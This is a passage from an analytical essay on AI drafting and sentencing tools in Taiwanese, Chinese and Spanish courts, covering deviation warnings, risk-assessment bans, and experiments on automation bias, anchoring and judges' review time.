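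Isolation also does not affect the quality of what enters the file. 蘇 quotes a senior prosecutor who now occasionally receives complaints and defence papers with traces of AI writing. Some run to dozens of pages and list irrelevant provisions. In June 2026 the Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for prosecutors, started a project to build its own large language model for legal work. If prosecutors one day use such a model to write indictments, a court tool that relies on the indictment will base its draft on AI-written text. The ministry promises that people will make the final judgment, but a mistake that the prosecutor missed would look like an official finding when it reached the court.

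The judge's independence of mind is a separate problem. In *生成式AI作為司法人員決策輔助工具的可能性初探* (2024), 張 interviewed three Taiwanese judges and two prosecutors and had them put legal questions to ChatGPT. 張 found that court routines favour the technology, while judicial discretion and the free evaluation of evidence may limit it. 張 advises the courts to address technical problems and automation bias before they adopt generative AI, and to set up review and supervision. Five interviews can't show how common automation bias is among Taiwanese judges, but the advice applies equally to a system the courts host themselves, because a judge who accepts suggestions too readily will do so wherever the system is hosted.

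Local hosting could even add to the pressure on judges. When a court controls the machine, its administrators may be able to see when a judge opened a draft, what the judge asked and how much of the text changed. Those records would help to investigate a wrongful conviction, but a court president could also use them to identify judges who are slow or unusually sceptical of the software. The documents on Nantou's tools do not discuss who may read such records.

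### Taichung's purchased product

The Taichung District Court has bought an enterprise AI product for its staff to test, according to its press release of 9 April 2026, *中院深耕AI智慧司法* (臺灣臺中地方法院, 2026). The court's president, Wang Hanzhang, said staff feedback would help the court decide which licences to buy the following year. The court did not name the product or say where it runs, but enterprise versions of commercial AI tools usually run on the supplier's servers rather than the customer's own.

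The Judicial Yuan is developing an on-premises program that masks personal data. It could make sending text to an outside service safer, but removing the names from the brandy case would still leave the time, the breath-alcohol reading and an unusual story that a neighbour would recognise.

At the April event, Zhuang Zheyun (莊哲昀), an outside trainer who heads a digital training company, recommended that courts using such products buy the enterprise version and switch off the setting that lets the supplier use their data to improve its model. Zhuang also proposed three layers of protection: staff would sort data by sensitivity and never enter confidential cases, the judge would treat AI output as reference and keep the final decision, and the court would save the instructions (prompts) that staff give the model.

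These are a trainer's recommendations, and the court has not announced that it has adopted them as rules. They are sensible, and the last one partly answers the groups' 2023 complaint that nobody might be able to reconstruct how a draft was produced. Saved prompts would show whether a judge asked for "a summary of the friend's statement" or for "reasons to reject the friend's statement", but not whether the judge then read the statement. To measure how closely judges review the drafts, a court would also have to keep the drafts.

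Zhuang advised judges to begin with polishing language and summarising the points in dispute. Under the suggested procedure, AI writes a draft, an assistant reviews it, and the judge confirms it. This is fine for a letter to a land registry, but for a judgment it fits badly with the Judicial Yuan's rule that the judge must weigh the evidence in person. The judge would see a draft that the assistant had already checked and approved. The assistant might well catch an invented citation, but a judge who relied on that check would have even less reason to read the case file.

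### The proposal for red, yellow and green zones

Liu Ying-Ting proposes a more systematic way to draw the line. The thesis compares Taiwan with US federal courts and several US states, and uses interviews with judges' assistants and people training to be judges or prosecutors. It concentrates on judgments, which concern the core of judicial power, and, at the other extreme, enforcement documents, which are highly procedural and standardised. The resulting "traffic light model" is based on how closely a text touches the core of judging.

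| Zone | What it covers | Rule for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Red | The core of a judgment, including forming a view of the evidence, finding facts and applying the law | Forbidden |
| Yellow | Uses between the two extremes | Allowed if a person must review the output, the output is traceable, and nobody enters non-public material |
| Green | Routine, highly standardised enforcement documents | Allowed in principle, with final confirmation by a person |

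This is a student's proposal, and the Judicial Yuan has not adopted it. It sets different levels of checking for different documents, which the guidelines, as reported, do not. Most of the enforcement tools that Nantou is testing would fit the green zone. Mistakes in these routine documents can still do harm. An order that fails to release a debtor's wages can leave a family without rent money, so such mistakes have to be caught at the final confirmation.

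The red zone would rule out the 2023 drafting tool, which wrote the facts and the legal reasons. Liu Ying-Ting justifies the ban partly by the errors that language models make and the difficulty of explaining their output. Better models make fewer errors, but their output is still hard to explain. The duty to give reasons is a firmer basis for the ban, because it requires the court to explain why it decided as it did, and a model that writes plausible reasons afterwards has no access to what persuaded the judge. Su Kai-ping's *人工智慧時代的司法韌性* (2026) makes a related distinction between technology that is only a better tool and technology that forces a society to reconsider constitutional principles, and puts AI-assisted sentencing in the second group.

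The zones are harder to apply inside a single judgment. In the brandy case, "The defendant drank the alcohol before driving" is clearly red, and the date of the hearing is harmless. A summary of the friend's statement falls somewhere between the two, because it looks like preparatory work but could leave out the words "only water".

If that summary falls in the yellow zone, another condition bars the judge from entering the friend's statement even into a computer with no internet connection, because the statement is not public. The Judicial Yuan's guidelines, by contrast, expressly allow AI to summarise material for the judge. A ban on non-public input makes sense for a commercial chatbot, but courts build isolated systems so that they can use such material safely. If the condition applied only to outside services, a judge in Nantou could have AI summarise the statement and would still have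 to read the original before deciding whether to believe the friend.

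## Sentencing suggestions and warnings of departure from past cases

Software can influence a prison sentence without drafting any of the judgment, because the sentence is a number. Sentencing tools compare a case with earlier ones and give the judge a list of similar judgments, a range of penalties or a single predicted sentence. In some Chinese courts, the software also checks the sentence after the judge has chosen it and issues a deviation warning if it is too far from the prediction. Taiwan's courts offer judges statistics on past penalties. Spain's restrictions mainly target tools that assess the defendant as a person.

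### From the features of a case to a number of months

A sentencing tool needs past judgments in a form that a computer can count. Its designers choose features, such as the breath reading or a confession. People or software then record which features each judgment has, a step developers call labelling.

Suppose the court convicts the driver with the brandy bottle, and the tool holds eight earlier cases with similar breath readings. All the figures in this example are invented.

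| Earlier case (invented) | Accident | Response to the charge | Sentence in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Confessed | 2 |
| B | No | Confessed | 2 |
| C | No | Confessed | 3 |
| D | No | Denied | 4 |
| E | Yes | Confessed | 3 |
| F | Yes | Denied | 4 |
| G | Yes | Denied | 5 |
| H | Yes | Denied | 6 |

The driver hit a kerb and hurt nobody. If the tool does not count that as an accident, it compares the driver with cases A to D, where the sentences run from two to four months and average 2.75. If it does, it compares the driver with cases E to H, where they run from three to six months and average 4.5. The driver's conduct is the same either way, so the difference comes from how the tool's designer chose to classify hitting a kerb.

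A narrower search returns fewer but closer matches. If the judge also filters for defendants who denied the charge, only case D remains among the cases without an accident, so the "usual" sentence is just the sentence given in case D.

A statistical model gets around this by using all eight cases at once. A simple model assigns each feature a fixed number of months, choosing the numbers that make the squared errors on the past cases as small as possible. For these cases it gives:

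predicted months = 2.29 + 0.83 × accident + 1.83 × denial

Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if not. The driver denied the charge, so the prediction is about five months with an accident and 4.1 without. The formula adds 1.83 months for a denial. Courts often reduce a sentence for a confession, but the formula does not distinguish that discount from a penalty for putting up a defence.

Real tools use more features and more flexible methods. *人工智能在司法量刑中的应用沿革与技术演进* (Yu Miao and colleagues, 2021) discusses sentencing tools built on random forests, which combine the answers from many branching sets of questions, and on BERT, a language model that can pick features out of a text. It also criticizes existing projects for often leaving the algorithm and its effects unclear.

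Oh (2026), in *Governing adjudication with AI*, reviews Korean research on predicting judgments and argues that guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence should be separate targets. As the brandy case shows, a model trained only on convictions will return a number of months for a driver who ought to be acquitted, because it cannot output "not guilty". Oh also wants courts to start with models that show how much each feature contributed. With the formula above, a judge can see that the kerb added 0.83 months and decide to ignore it.

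### Similar cases and predicted sentences in China

Chinese courts first tried to reduce unexplained differences in sentencing through written guidelines. *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路* (Wang Yijue, 2025) dates the drafting stage to roughly 2003 to 2013 and the general use of the guidelines to 2014. Under the guidelines, a judge sets a starting point, adds to it for the seriousness of the offence, and adjusts the result by percentages for circumstances such as surrender to the police.

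Cai (2023), in *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案*, would keep the guidelines but add a searchable system of past sentences. A judge could find the closest cases and see what happened in them, which factors counted, and how the penalties were distributed. Cai points to such systems in Canada, Australia, Japan and several other countries, and expects a similar system to reduce the guidelines' tendency to restrict judges' discretion.

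China already has much of the technology. An SPC system automatically recommends similar cases to the judge. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, a tool used in Inner Mongolia called Faxin Zhitui extracts the basic facts of a case and produces a report with similar cases, relevant provisions and other cases involving the same parties. It reportedly searches more than 120 million judgments.

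Guidance that the SPC issued on a trial basis in 2020 requires judges to search for similar cases when, for example, there is no clear rule, the case is going to the adjudication committee, or a court leader demands a search. Judges should normally follow the SPC's selected "guiding cases", while other judgments are only for reference.

Prediction tools go further and suggest the penalty. The best known is Xiao Baogong, or "Little Lord Bao", named after a medieval official famous for fair judgments. It uses information about the case and earlier judgments in similar cases to suggest a sentence, which judges may reject. Shanghai's 206 System, which the city's high court developed with the company iFlytek, mainly checks evidence but also recommends sentences. In drink-driving cases, software in some courts lets the judge select factors such as the blood alcohol level and the damage, then displays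 the average past sentence. An average alone doesn't show how much sentences vary. In the invented example, the average is 4.5 months, but the sentences range from three months to six.

Prosecutors also use Xiao Baogong, which makes its suggestions harder for judges to ignore, even though they are formally free to reject them. When a Chinese defendant admits guilt and accepts punishment, the prosecutor recommends a sentence, and the court should generally adopt it. If the prosecutor and the judge both use the software, the recommendation and the judge's check will agree. The judge may take this as confirmation, although both figures come from the same calculation.

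A software company, rather than a court, may decide which cases are "similar". A Chinese law professor quoted by Chen warned that technology companies and capital could erode judicial power. The kerb example shows this on a very small scale, because a judge can argue with a colleague about whether it was an accident but may never learn that a programmer has already decided.

### After a deviation warning

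Jiangsu's high court has a platform that finds similar cases, helps with sentencing, corrects errors and issues deviation warnings. According to the Blavatnik School, it takes material from the case file, compares the predicted sentence with the actual one, and issues a warning when the "deviance ratio" exceeds a fixed threshold. The School does not give the formula or the threshold. An obvious version of the ratio would be:

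deviation = difference between actual and predicted sentence ÷ predicted sentence

Suppose the threshold is 30% and the judge gives the driver three months. If the kerb does not count as an accident, the tool predicts 2.75 months, the deviation is 9%, and the judge gets no warning. If the kerb does count, the prediction is 4.5 months, the deviation is 33%, and the judge gets a warning. A ratio like this is also very sensitive when sentences are short. Giving three months when the tool predicts two is a deviation of 50%, while giving eleven years when it predicts ten is a deviation of 10%.

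Svetlicinii, in *Integrating artificial intelligence in the justice system*, a 2022 commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, writes that a warning would require the judge to give additional explanations for the difference. The judge can presumably clear the warning by changing the sentence instead. The SPC's 2022 Opinions encourage courts to develop these warnings but do not set out what a judge must do after receiving one.

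According to Svetlicinii, courts introduced the warnings after their leaders stopped signing off on most judgments. The courts needed another way to keep similar cases consistent and guard against corruption, so the SPC advised them to have judges check past cases, and the software replaced part of the leaders' supervision.

But the supervisors remain in place, and the Opinions classify deviation warnings as tools for court management. The SPC's 2015 opinions on judicial responsibility allow court leaders to demand a report when a decision may conflict with similar judgments of the same court or a higher one. A deviation warning gives them evidence of such a conflict, and they can then send the case to the adjudication committee.

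A judge who gives twice the usual sentence ought to have a reason, and the defendant and the appeal court ought to know it. An automatic check can also catch a typing error or a bribe that nobody would notice from one judgment alone. If the judge responds to the warning by just adding a paragraph to the published reasons, the warning has probably improved the judgment.

Judges owe an extra explanation only when they depart from the predicted sentence. A judge with a heavy caseload can therefore save time by accepting the prediction, even when it fits the case badly. If the explanation goes to a division head, the judge also has to consider how repeated warnings will look at the next evaluation. The judge still sets the sentence, but a warning that must be answered is more than reference material. How much pressure it adds depends mostly on whether superiors receive the explanation and whether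 anyone counts the warnings.

### Taiwan's sentencing information system

Lien, Lin and Wang (2026), in *使用統計分析與機器學習推動法事實研究*, trace Taiwan's sentencing information system to a Kaohsiung court's judgment in a case of sexual assault on a young child. The judgment provoked a large protest in Taipei in September 2010, and the Judicial Yuan then began building the system to show judges the penalties in similar cases and reduce unexplained differences in sentencing.

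*Answering “why only a light penalty?” for drink-driving*, from PDIS, a government office for digital innovation, describes a sentencing aid that a Judicial Yuan team built from about 50,000 drink-driving judgments. Anyone could enter factors such as the breath reading and the type of vehicle, then see a range of penalties and similar cases. The team hoped this would help people understand sentences that seemed too light.

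These aims can conflict. In February 2011, the protesters published their own analysis, which concluded that sentences for sexual offences were generally light. If they were right, a database of past sentences could make sentencing more consistent while keeping it too lenient. Drink-driving presents a similar problem. Tseng (2024), in *不能安全駕駛罪量刑因素量化實證研究*, cites earlier research which found that heavier statutory penalties for the offence had not changed the sentences courts gave. A judge who consulted the statistics would see the old pattern and might reasonably assume it was correct.

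Su Kai-ping, the legal scholar cited above, distinguishes two generations of the system and places AI in the second. AI mainly takes over the work of reading judgments. For a project commissioned by the Judicial Yuan, Lu and Wang (2025, *AI與量刑*) had people label the sentencing considerations in 1,240 judgments on eight sexual offences, then used the labels to train software that marks the same considerations in new judgments. They also made the system's interface easier to use.

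Lien and colleagues date the arrival of AI to 2020 and mention a fact-based and an evaluation-based version. The fact-based version takes its features from the judgment's description of the crime. It can find similar cases, but the features it uses may not have mattered to the judges who decided them. Some judges have asked what the type of vehicle, or being stopped in a city instead of a township, has to do with a drink-driver's culpability. They also object to breath-alcohol bands, because a reading depends partly on the body's metabolism and may not measure how blameworthy the driver was.

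Lien and colleagues prefer to start from the reasons judges give for the sentence, since Taiwanese law requires courts to record them. They admit that the fact-based method could reveal influences that judges do not write down, such as ethnicity or region.

Another weakness is that the system uses only district court judgments, many of which are changed on appeal. From 2017 to 2021, the share of criminal appeals that Taiwan's High Court dismissed fell from 58.6% to 49.4%, and it set aside the original judgment in roughly 40% of cases. For offences with frequent appeals, some of the sentences the system shows judges have therefore been overturned. The gun-crime section also lacked an option for modified guns, although possession of non-standard guns makes up most cases under the most common provision. Lien and colleagues suspect that such faults help explain why judges have not used the system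 much.

The Judicial Yuan's information system provides only descriptive statistics about the past cases that match a search, so as not to influence the individual decision directly. In an individual case, this is much milder than a Chinese deviation warning, because the judge asks for the figures and gets no warning if the sentence differs from them. But the Judicial Yuan has also built a "sentencing trend suggestion system", which, judging by its name, may do more than describe past cases. Its 2023 drafting tool was also meant to estimate the sentence and put it in the draft.

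### Su Kai-ping's constitutional objection

In *以人工智慧輔佐法院之刑罰裁量* (2025), Su Kai-ping draws on behavioural research to argue that flaws in human judgment give judges a reason to seek help from machines. The article compares Taiwan's two generations of sentencing systems with COMPAS, software used in several US jurisdictions to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Su concludes that forcing judges to follow a machine's sentence would make penalties more uniform but could invade the core of judicial power. Su also concludes that the public would not readily accept such sentences, because the technology is not transparent or explainable enough.

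Su Kai-ping's 2026 article is about AI that assists judges, who remain free to disagree with it. Su argues that using AI in the second-generation system may still violate due process and the right to litigate, equality, and the principle that punishment must be proportionate to the crime. On this view, better engineering alone will not remove the problem.

The brandy case suggests how each objection might apply in practice. Due process requires that the driver be able to contest what counts against them. If software has wrongly labelled several earlier cases as "no accident", the statistics are wrong, but neither the driver nor the judge can see the error without rereading those judgments. Equality requires treating like cases alike and relevantly different cases differently. A tool with no field for a seriously ill child at home will group the driver with people who have no such responsibility.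 Proportionality requires the punishment to match this driver's guilt, but an average of past sentences shows only what other people received.

The Judicial Yuan's best answer is that the judge still decides the sentence, since the system only describes past cases. A judge can still consider the sick child that the system left out. Judges have also always compared cases from memory, with no record that a defendant could check, so a database is an improvement. This answer works fairly well for an optional search that lists the underlying cases. It works less well when the software puts a predicted sentence into a draft, because the judge then has to make the effort to remove it.

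Ho (2025), in *法官與演算法*, also finds algorithmic bias and a lack of transparency in Taiwan's current system. The thesis proposes a statute that defines the limits of sentencing tools, more training for judges, and an independent body to review the technology. These measures would help with errors and secrecy but do little about proportionality, since even a perfectly accurate average is based on other people's cases.

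### Spain's ban on profiling and risk assessment

Clause 8(e) of the 2026 instruction from Spain's Consejo General del Poder Judicial (CGPJ) forbids judges to use AI to profile people, predict behaviour, assess risks or classify individuals, except where the rules in force expressly authorise it. The ban applies to official tools, since other clauses already keep outside tools away from court data. The instruction's word for the rules that can create an exception, *normativa*, can cover regulations as well as statutes, so on its wording the clause does not always require an act of parliament.

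Suppose a tool used the driver's age, job, address and record to estimate the chance of another drink-driving offence. Clause 8(e) would forbid the judge to use it without express authority. The judge may still have to make that prediction without AI, because Spain's Criminal Code lets a court suspend a short prison sentence if it is reasonable to expect that prison is not needed to prevent new offences.

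The clause is less clear about sentencing statistics. Clause 6 lets judges use AI to find case law and analyse documents, so a search for similar drink-driving judgments is allowed. A tool that predicts a driver's sentence from job, family and past convictions comes closer to "classifying" a person and would probably breach clause 8(e). A judge who simply adopted its figure would also breach the ban on delegating decisions. A tool that sorted past cases by breath-alcohol reading and showed the spread of sentences would be easier to defend.

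The instruction names no authorised tool, but two older systems produce risk assessments that reach criminal judges through other officials' reports. Police use VioGén to estimate the danger to a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner, and the court that decides on her protection can receive the result. Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi to assess how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and the result can be used in reports to the judges who supervise prison sentences. Neither system proposes a penalty at trial. Clause 8(e) addresses judges' own use of AI, so it does not clearly apply to a score in a police or prison report, even though such a score can influence a judge just as much as one the judge requested.

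In the instruction's preamble, the CGPJ notes that the EU's AI Act lists as high-risk systems that assess the risk of offending or reoffending, or that profile people during criminal proceedings. The Act generally permits high-risk systems under conditions, whereas the instruction forbids judges to use them unless another rule allows it.

*智慧政府資料驅動決策的法治挑戰* (邱文聰, 2025) gives a reason to treat risk scores more strictly than sentencing statistics. The article is about fully automated government decisions, and it distinguishes AI that imitates past legal decisions from AI that discovers new correlations. 邱文聰 considers imitation compatible with the rule of law under certain conditions, but sees discovering correlations as more dangerous because it keeps producing new grounds for the state to intervene in people's lives. A tool that reports the sentences earlier drink-drivers received keeps to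 considerations that courts have used. A risk model might find that people from the driver's postcode reoffend more often, which a judge could not decently give as a reason for a longer sentence.

Few European court tools are labelled as predictive. A list that Greece's justice ministry took from CEPEJ's register of court AI in February 2026 has four systems under prediction of litigation outcomes and 70 under decision support. But decision support is a broad category that could well include tools that suggest outcomes.

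### Consistency and the individual sentence

王 (2022), a judge who presides over a criminal division in Taiwan's Yunlin District Court, writes in *政府採購法第87條的量刑因子及操作基準* that courts hardly investigate the facts relevant to sentencing, say little about why they chose a penalty, and often reach different results in similar cases. 王 thinks it is not enough to reply that every defendant is different.

If two drivers with the same alcohol reading, record and circumstances get two months and five months in neighbouring courtrooms, one of them spends three extra months in prison because of how the court allocated its cases. Each judgment looks acceptable by itself, and an appeal court that sees only one of them may well uphold it. The difference is visible only when someone compares the two. Outsiders can increasingly make such comparisons in Taiwan, where a university group has released a test version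 of a database with about two million district court criminal judgments. Wang Daw-Wei (2026), in *為量化法實證研究添加一個工具*, stresses that the database describes sentences and that it is for lawyers to decide whether they are reasonable.

Comparison with past cases can also help a judge fit a sentence to the individual. A judge who says a driver deserves leniency must mean a lower sentence than some other, and knowing the usual sentence makes it easier to explain why this one is lower.

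However, the sentences other people received are not a reason to punish the driver. Ho worries that judges who rely heavily on these systems will stop asking why they are punishing. Wang Yijue makes a related point about China: a precisely predicted sentence may still be unjust, and pursuing precision can make judges lose the flexibility they gained from experience, until in practice they follow a tool meant to assist them. A single predicted number combines the part of a sentence that reflects responsibility for the crime with the part meant to prevent new crimes, and Wang would separate the two.

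High predictability can also mislead. Lien and colleagues trained a model on 1,341 final judgments in Taiwanese gun cases, and its predictions were wrong by only 4.42 months on average. Judges seem to sentence these offences more consistently than their critics suppose, but part of the accuracy may come from the narrow spread of the sentences, which clustered at or below the statutory minimum. The model's accuracy does not show whether the judges are right to be lenient or the legislature set the minimum too high.

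Warnings may narrow the range of sentences further. If judges move towards the average to avoid explaining themselves, next year's data will contain fewer unusual sentences, the predicted ranges will shrink, and sentences that used to pass without a warning will begin to trigger one. The courts will look more consistent on paper. Some of the lost variation will have been arbitrary, but some will have reflected mercy or a judge's well-founded view that the usual sentence was wrong.

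Consistency seems a good enough reason to show judges past cases, but not to give them a single suggested sentence. A list showing the full range of sentences lets the judge see why one case brought four months and another six. It is also better for the judge to choose a provisional sentence before seeing the list, since an initial figure can influence later ones.

A duty to explain should then cover the usual sentence as well as the unusual one. Taiwanese judgments would often fail to meet this duty. An analysis published by the Judicial Yuan confirms that most of them still list the defendant's personal circumstances without weighing them. A driver who receives the average sentence after such a list has been treated consistently, but still does not know what purpose the sentence serves.

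## Whether a judge who starts from a draft still decides

Spain's validation, China's auxiliary principle and Taiwan's duty to judge in person all assume that a judge can review a draft independently. Put as an argument, the assumption has four premises:

1. The judge has time to learn the case from the file and the hearing, and doesn't rely on the draft for it.
2. The judge notices when the draft is wrong.
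3. Reading the draft does not change the judge's own view of the case, except where it offers a good reason.
4. A judge who disagrees with the draft changes it.

If all four conditions hold, the signed judgment is the judge's own decision, no matter who or what wrote the text, but if any of them fails, the decision may be somebody else's.

Two biases cast doubt on the argument that a judge who starts from a draft still decides. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Anchoring is the tendency for a first number or proposal to influence a later judgment, and it can affect even a judge who checks every line.

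### Experiments with language models

The closest test of a reviewer's work comes from Los Angeles, where companies that buy unpaid debts ask the court for up to 30,000 default judgments a year. The debtors in these cases have not answered the claim, so only the court checks the papers. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant that compares each request with seven legal requirements (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). It marks each requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to the supporting passage in the file.

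Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes, and a randomly chosen group received the assistant. All the students reviewed twelve cases, with a limit of ten minutes each. Those with the assistant assessed more of the requirements correctly, by 5.3 percentage points, and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted a few where unaided students had reached the right answer.

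The benefit varied with the kind of error. In 18 reviews the amount requested did not match the original complaint. Unaided students caught 11 of these mismatches and assisted students 17. In six other reviews the papers did not prove who owned the debt, and each group caught three. Six reviews are too few to prove much, but Worledge and colleagues say the ownership check takes substantial reasoning, not only a search.

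These results should apply to the parts of a draft judgment that a judge can check against a single passage, such as the time of the driver's breath test. They are a poor guide to findings such as "the court does not believe that the defendant drank only at home", because no single passage proves or disproves them. The students also had to answer separately on every requirement, whereas a judge reading a finished draft gets no such prompts and can overlook a weak sentence.

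A second experiment tested whether people who start with AI stop thinking for themselves. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota gave about 100 law students an unfamiliar problem in property law. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* (2026) describes the four stages. First, one group wrote a memo from five sources with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other wrote it unaided. Everyone then answered questions from memory and wrote a second memo applying the law to new facts, both without AI. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with AI.

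The AI group's first memos were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* (2026), and the group also did better on the second memo, written without AI. Early AI use did not reduce understanding, though the professors had expected it to. But the students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so the AI group may simply have had better notes. In the final revision, weak memos often improved while strong ones sometimes got worse. A judge who lets a model polish good reasons therefore takes some risk of making them worse.

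In the largest trial, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly divided 1,559 working trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. One group of 1,197 received a chatbot built for Pakistan's courts, along with training in how to use it. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and 182 received only the general course.

Court records exist only by district, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts with different shares of judges who were trained first. A district with the median share resolved about 6.3% more cases a year than one with none, and the rate of appeals hardly changed. They also used a language model to compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the trial began. The model chose the later opinion in about 59% of pairs from the trained group, against 42% from the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers reviewed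 a sample of the pairs and made the same choice as the model about 71% of the time.

This is good evidence that AI help need not make judgments worse overall, but the trial did not measure how many wrong drafts the judges caught. Appeal rates are a weak substitute for that measure, as they were in Shenzhen, and reversals by higher courts will take years to appear. The chat records also show that in about a fifth of their requests, the judges handed over questions of substance, such as what the right decision was or what reasoning would support it. A request does not prove that the judge followed the answer, but the judges made these requests after being told in training that the decision was theirs.

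All three experiments used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Results had already improved since *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

### Errors that survive editing

Unlike the studies above, *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) had people edit complete texts that contained known mistakes. The texts were audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is on screen, so the task was far from legal work. Most editors left in some of the subtle errors. One such error placed a black circle around the centre of a nerve cell when the circle was around one section of it. The draft's wording also influenced how editors described a scene, even where they were free to rewrite it.

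A draft in the brandy case would make a comparable slip if it recorded that the friend "saw the driver drink water", when the friend had said that the driver drank *only* water. The draft's version is true but useless to the defence, and a reader without the statement open would see nothing wrong with it.

Another draft in the same experiment mentioned chili sauce. The software took this detail from a text description of the video. The editors could not see that description, so they had no way to check the detail. A judge would be in the same position if the tool took a detail from a similar case that it retrieved but did not display.

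Judges have far more practice weighing statements than beginners have describing videos, so judges may miss a different share of errors. The same mechanism probably applies to them, though, because it depends on how easily a reader can see that something is wrong.

Better models reduce the number of errors to find, but they may also make reviewers less alert. The number that get through is:

errors that survive = drafts × error rate × (1 − share the judge catches)

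Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and judges catch 60% of those errors. They catch 30 and miss 20. With a better model, only 1% of drafts contain a serious error, but judges relax because they seldom see one, and they catch only 20%. They now catch 2 and miss 8. Defendants as a group are better off with the better model, but review removes far fewer errors than before. A court that still describes review as the main safeguard is mistaken, because defendants are now protected mainly by the model's accuracy.

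### Sitting judges, anchors and risk scores

Evidence that numbers influence judges is older than language models. In the best-known experiment, from 2001, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked 167 US federal magistrate judges to read about a badly injured plaintiff and estimate the damages. Some first had to rule on a plainly hopeless request to dismiss the case because it was supposedly worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Judges who had not seen the request awarded $1,249,000 on average, while those who had seen it awarded $882,000, about 29% less. Discussions of AI, such as one from Thomson Reuters, still mention the experiment.

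In a 2006 German experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, legal professionals threw loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a three gave about five months on average, and those who rolled a nine gave about eight.

This finding applies most directly to a criminal sentence proposed in a draft. A judge has more reason to stay close to a figure that software has calculated from thousands of judgments than to one rolled on dice. The experiments are weaker evidence about whether a page of argument anchors a finding of fact.

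Field studies of judges who receive algorithmic advice suggest the opposite. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on scores that estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or reoffend. In the first randomised trial in real courts, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Yet their decisions were too strict or too lenient about as often as those of judges who had not seen it. In many cases, the judges would presumably have made the recommended decision without the score.

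Other American studies in the review found that judges often overrule such scores, and one found that the scores' influence shrank over the years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not show judges using the scores as a shortcut.

But a risk score is only one item alongside the case file. An American judge who disagrees with the score makes a different order, whereas a judge who disagrees with a draft conviction has to rewrite it.

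RisCanvi, Catalonia's prison risk tool, resembles drafting more closely, because officials see its assessment before they confirm or modify it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure showing that they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. These are prison officials, not judges, and a low rate of disagreement is harmless if the system is right. But RisCanvi was not especially accurate, since only 18% of the prisoners it classed as high risk went on to reoffend. Judges have a stronger tradition of independence than officials do, but it would be unwise to assume that this survives when confirming a draft takes less work than changing it.

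### Minutes per case

The premise about time is the one a court can check with simple arithmetic. The Los Angeles court's attorneys have about four minutes for each debt case, and the files run to about 55 pages, which leaves a little over four seconds a page. Law students whom Worledge and colleagues paid to apply the same requirements carefully needed 14 minutes. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had refused none for failing these requirements, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. No AI was involved, so people under enough pressure approve defective requests even without it.

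The Pakistani judges decide 115 cases a month and spend 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing, or 37 minutes per case.

A similar sum shows what happens to the time that a drafting tool saves. Take a criminal judge who closes 60 cases a month, about the Taiwanese average in 2022, and works 21 eight-hour days. That leaves 168 minutes per case. Suppose the hearing and correspondence take 60 minutes, reading the file takes 48, and writing the judgment takes the remaining 60. A tool then produces the draft in seconds, and the court decides how many more cases the judge can take:

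| Cases a month | Minutes per case | Left to review and correct the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 168 | 60 |
| 75 | 134 | 26 |
| 90 | 112 | 4 |

The split between tasks is invented, and real cases vary widely. A confession may need five minutes and the brandy case a whole day. But the pattern does not depend much on the exact numbers, because hearings and files take as long as before and each additional case leaves less time for review. If the caseload rises by half to 90, about the increase Shenzhen reported for its judges between 2024 and 2025, the judge has four minutes to compare a draft with the evidence. To get more time, the judge must skim the file, and then has no independent knowledge to compare the draft with.

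A judge with an hour per draft has a real chance of catching the missing "only". Whoever sets the caseload determines whether judges get that hour, and none of the three sets of rules limits caseloads.

### What judges already leave to assistants

Judges were signing texts drafted by other people long before software could write them. At a press conference on 4 June 2026 about the assistants who draft judgments in Taiwan, the Judicial Reform Foundation described drafting as a core part of the assistants' work and, according to the Central News Agency, said that some judges leave all of it to them. *盼改善司法過勞* (李宣萱, 2026), a report for the news site Newtalk, adds that the foundation called such judges "full delivery" (全額交割) judges, after a stock-market term, and wanted the practice strictly forbidden.

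The foundation was willing to let assistants draft. It pointed to the handbook for US federal law clerks, which lists drafting orders and opinions among their ordinary tasks and leaves final responsibility with the judge. The foundation argued that forming a view of the evidence is the part a judge cannot delegate, and that once the judge has done that and explained the main reasons, an assistant may write up those reasons.

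It proposed a rule with two requirements. The judge must give the assistant the gist of the ruling and the reasons for it. The assistant must record both and keep every version of the text in an electronic form that a third party can examine. The second requirement would also protect conscientious judges, some of whom now avoid delegating because colleagues might think them lazy.

People who defend AI drafting often cite this precedent, and it does show that a judge can decide a case without composing every sentence. It also shows that the judge did not always decide, even before courts used AI drafting tools. Judges have long deferred to other people's proposals, too. A 1975 study in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review found that American judges who claimed to weigh many factors in setting bail relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation.

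Some of the differences between a machine and an assistant favour the machine. Fatigue does not affect it, and a strong current model may well read a long file more thoroughly than an assistant who also has to stand in for an absent clerk. It can also draft both a conviction and an acquittal within a minute, which few judges would ask an assistant to do every day. A judge who reads both drafts can see the choice more clearly than one draft would allow.

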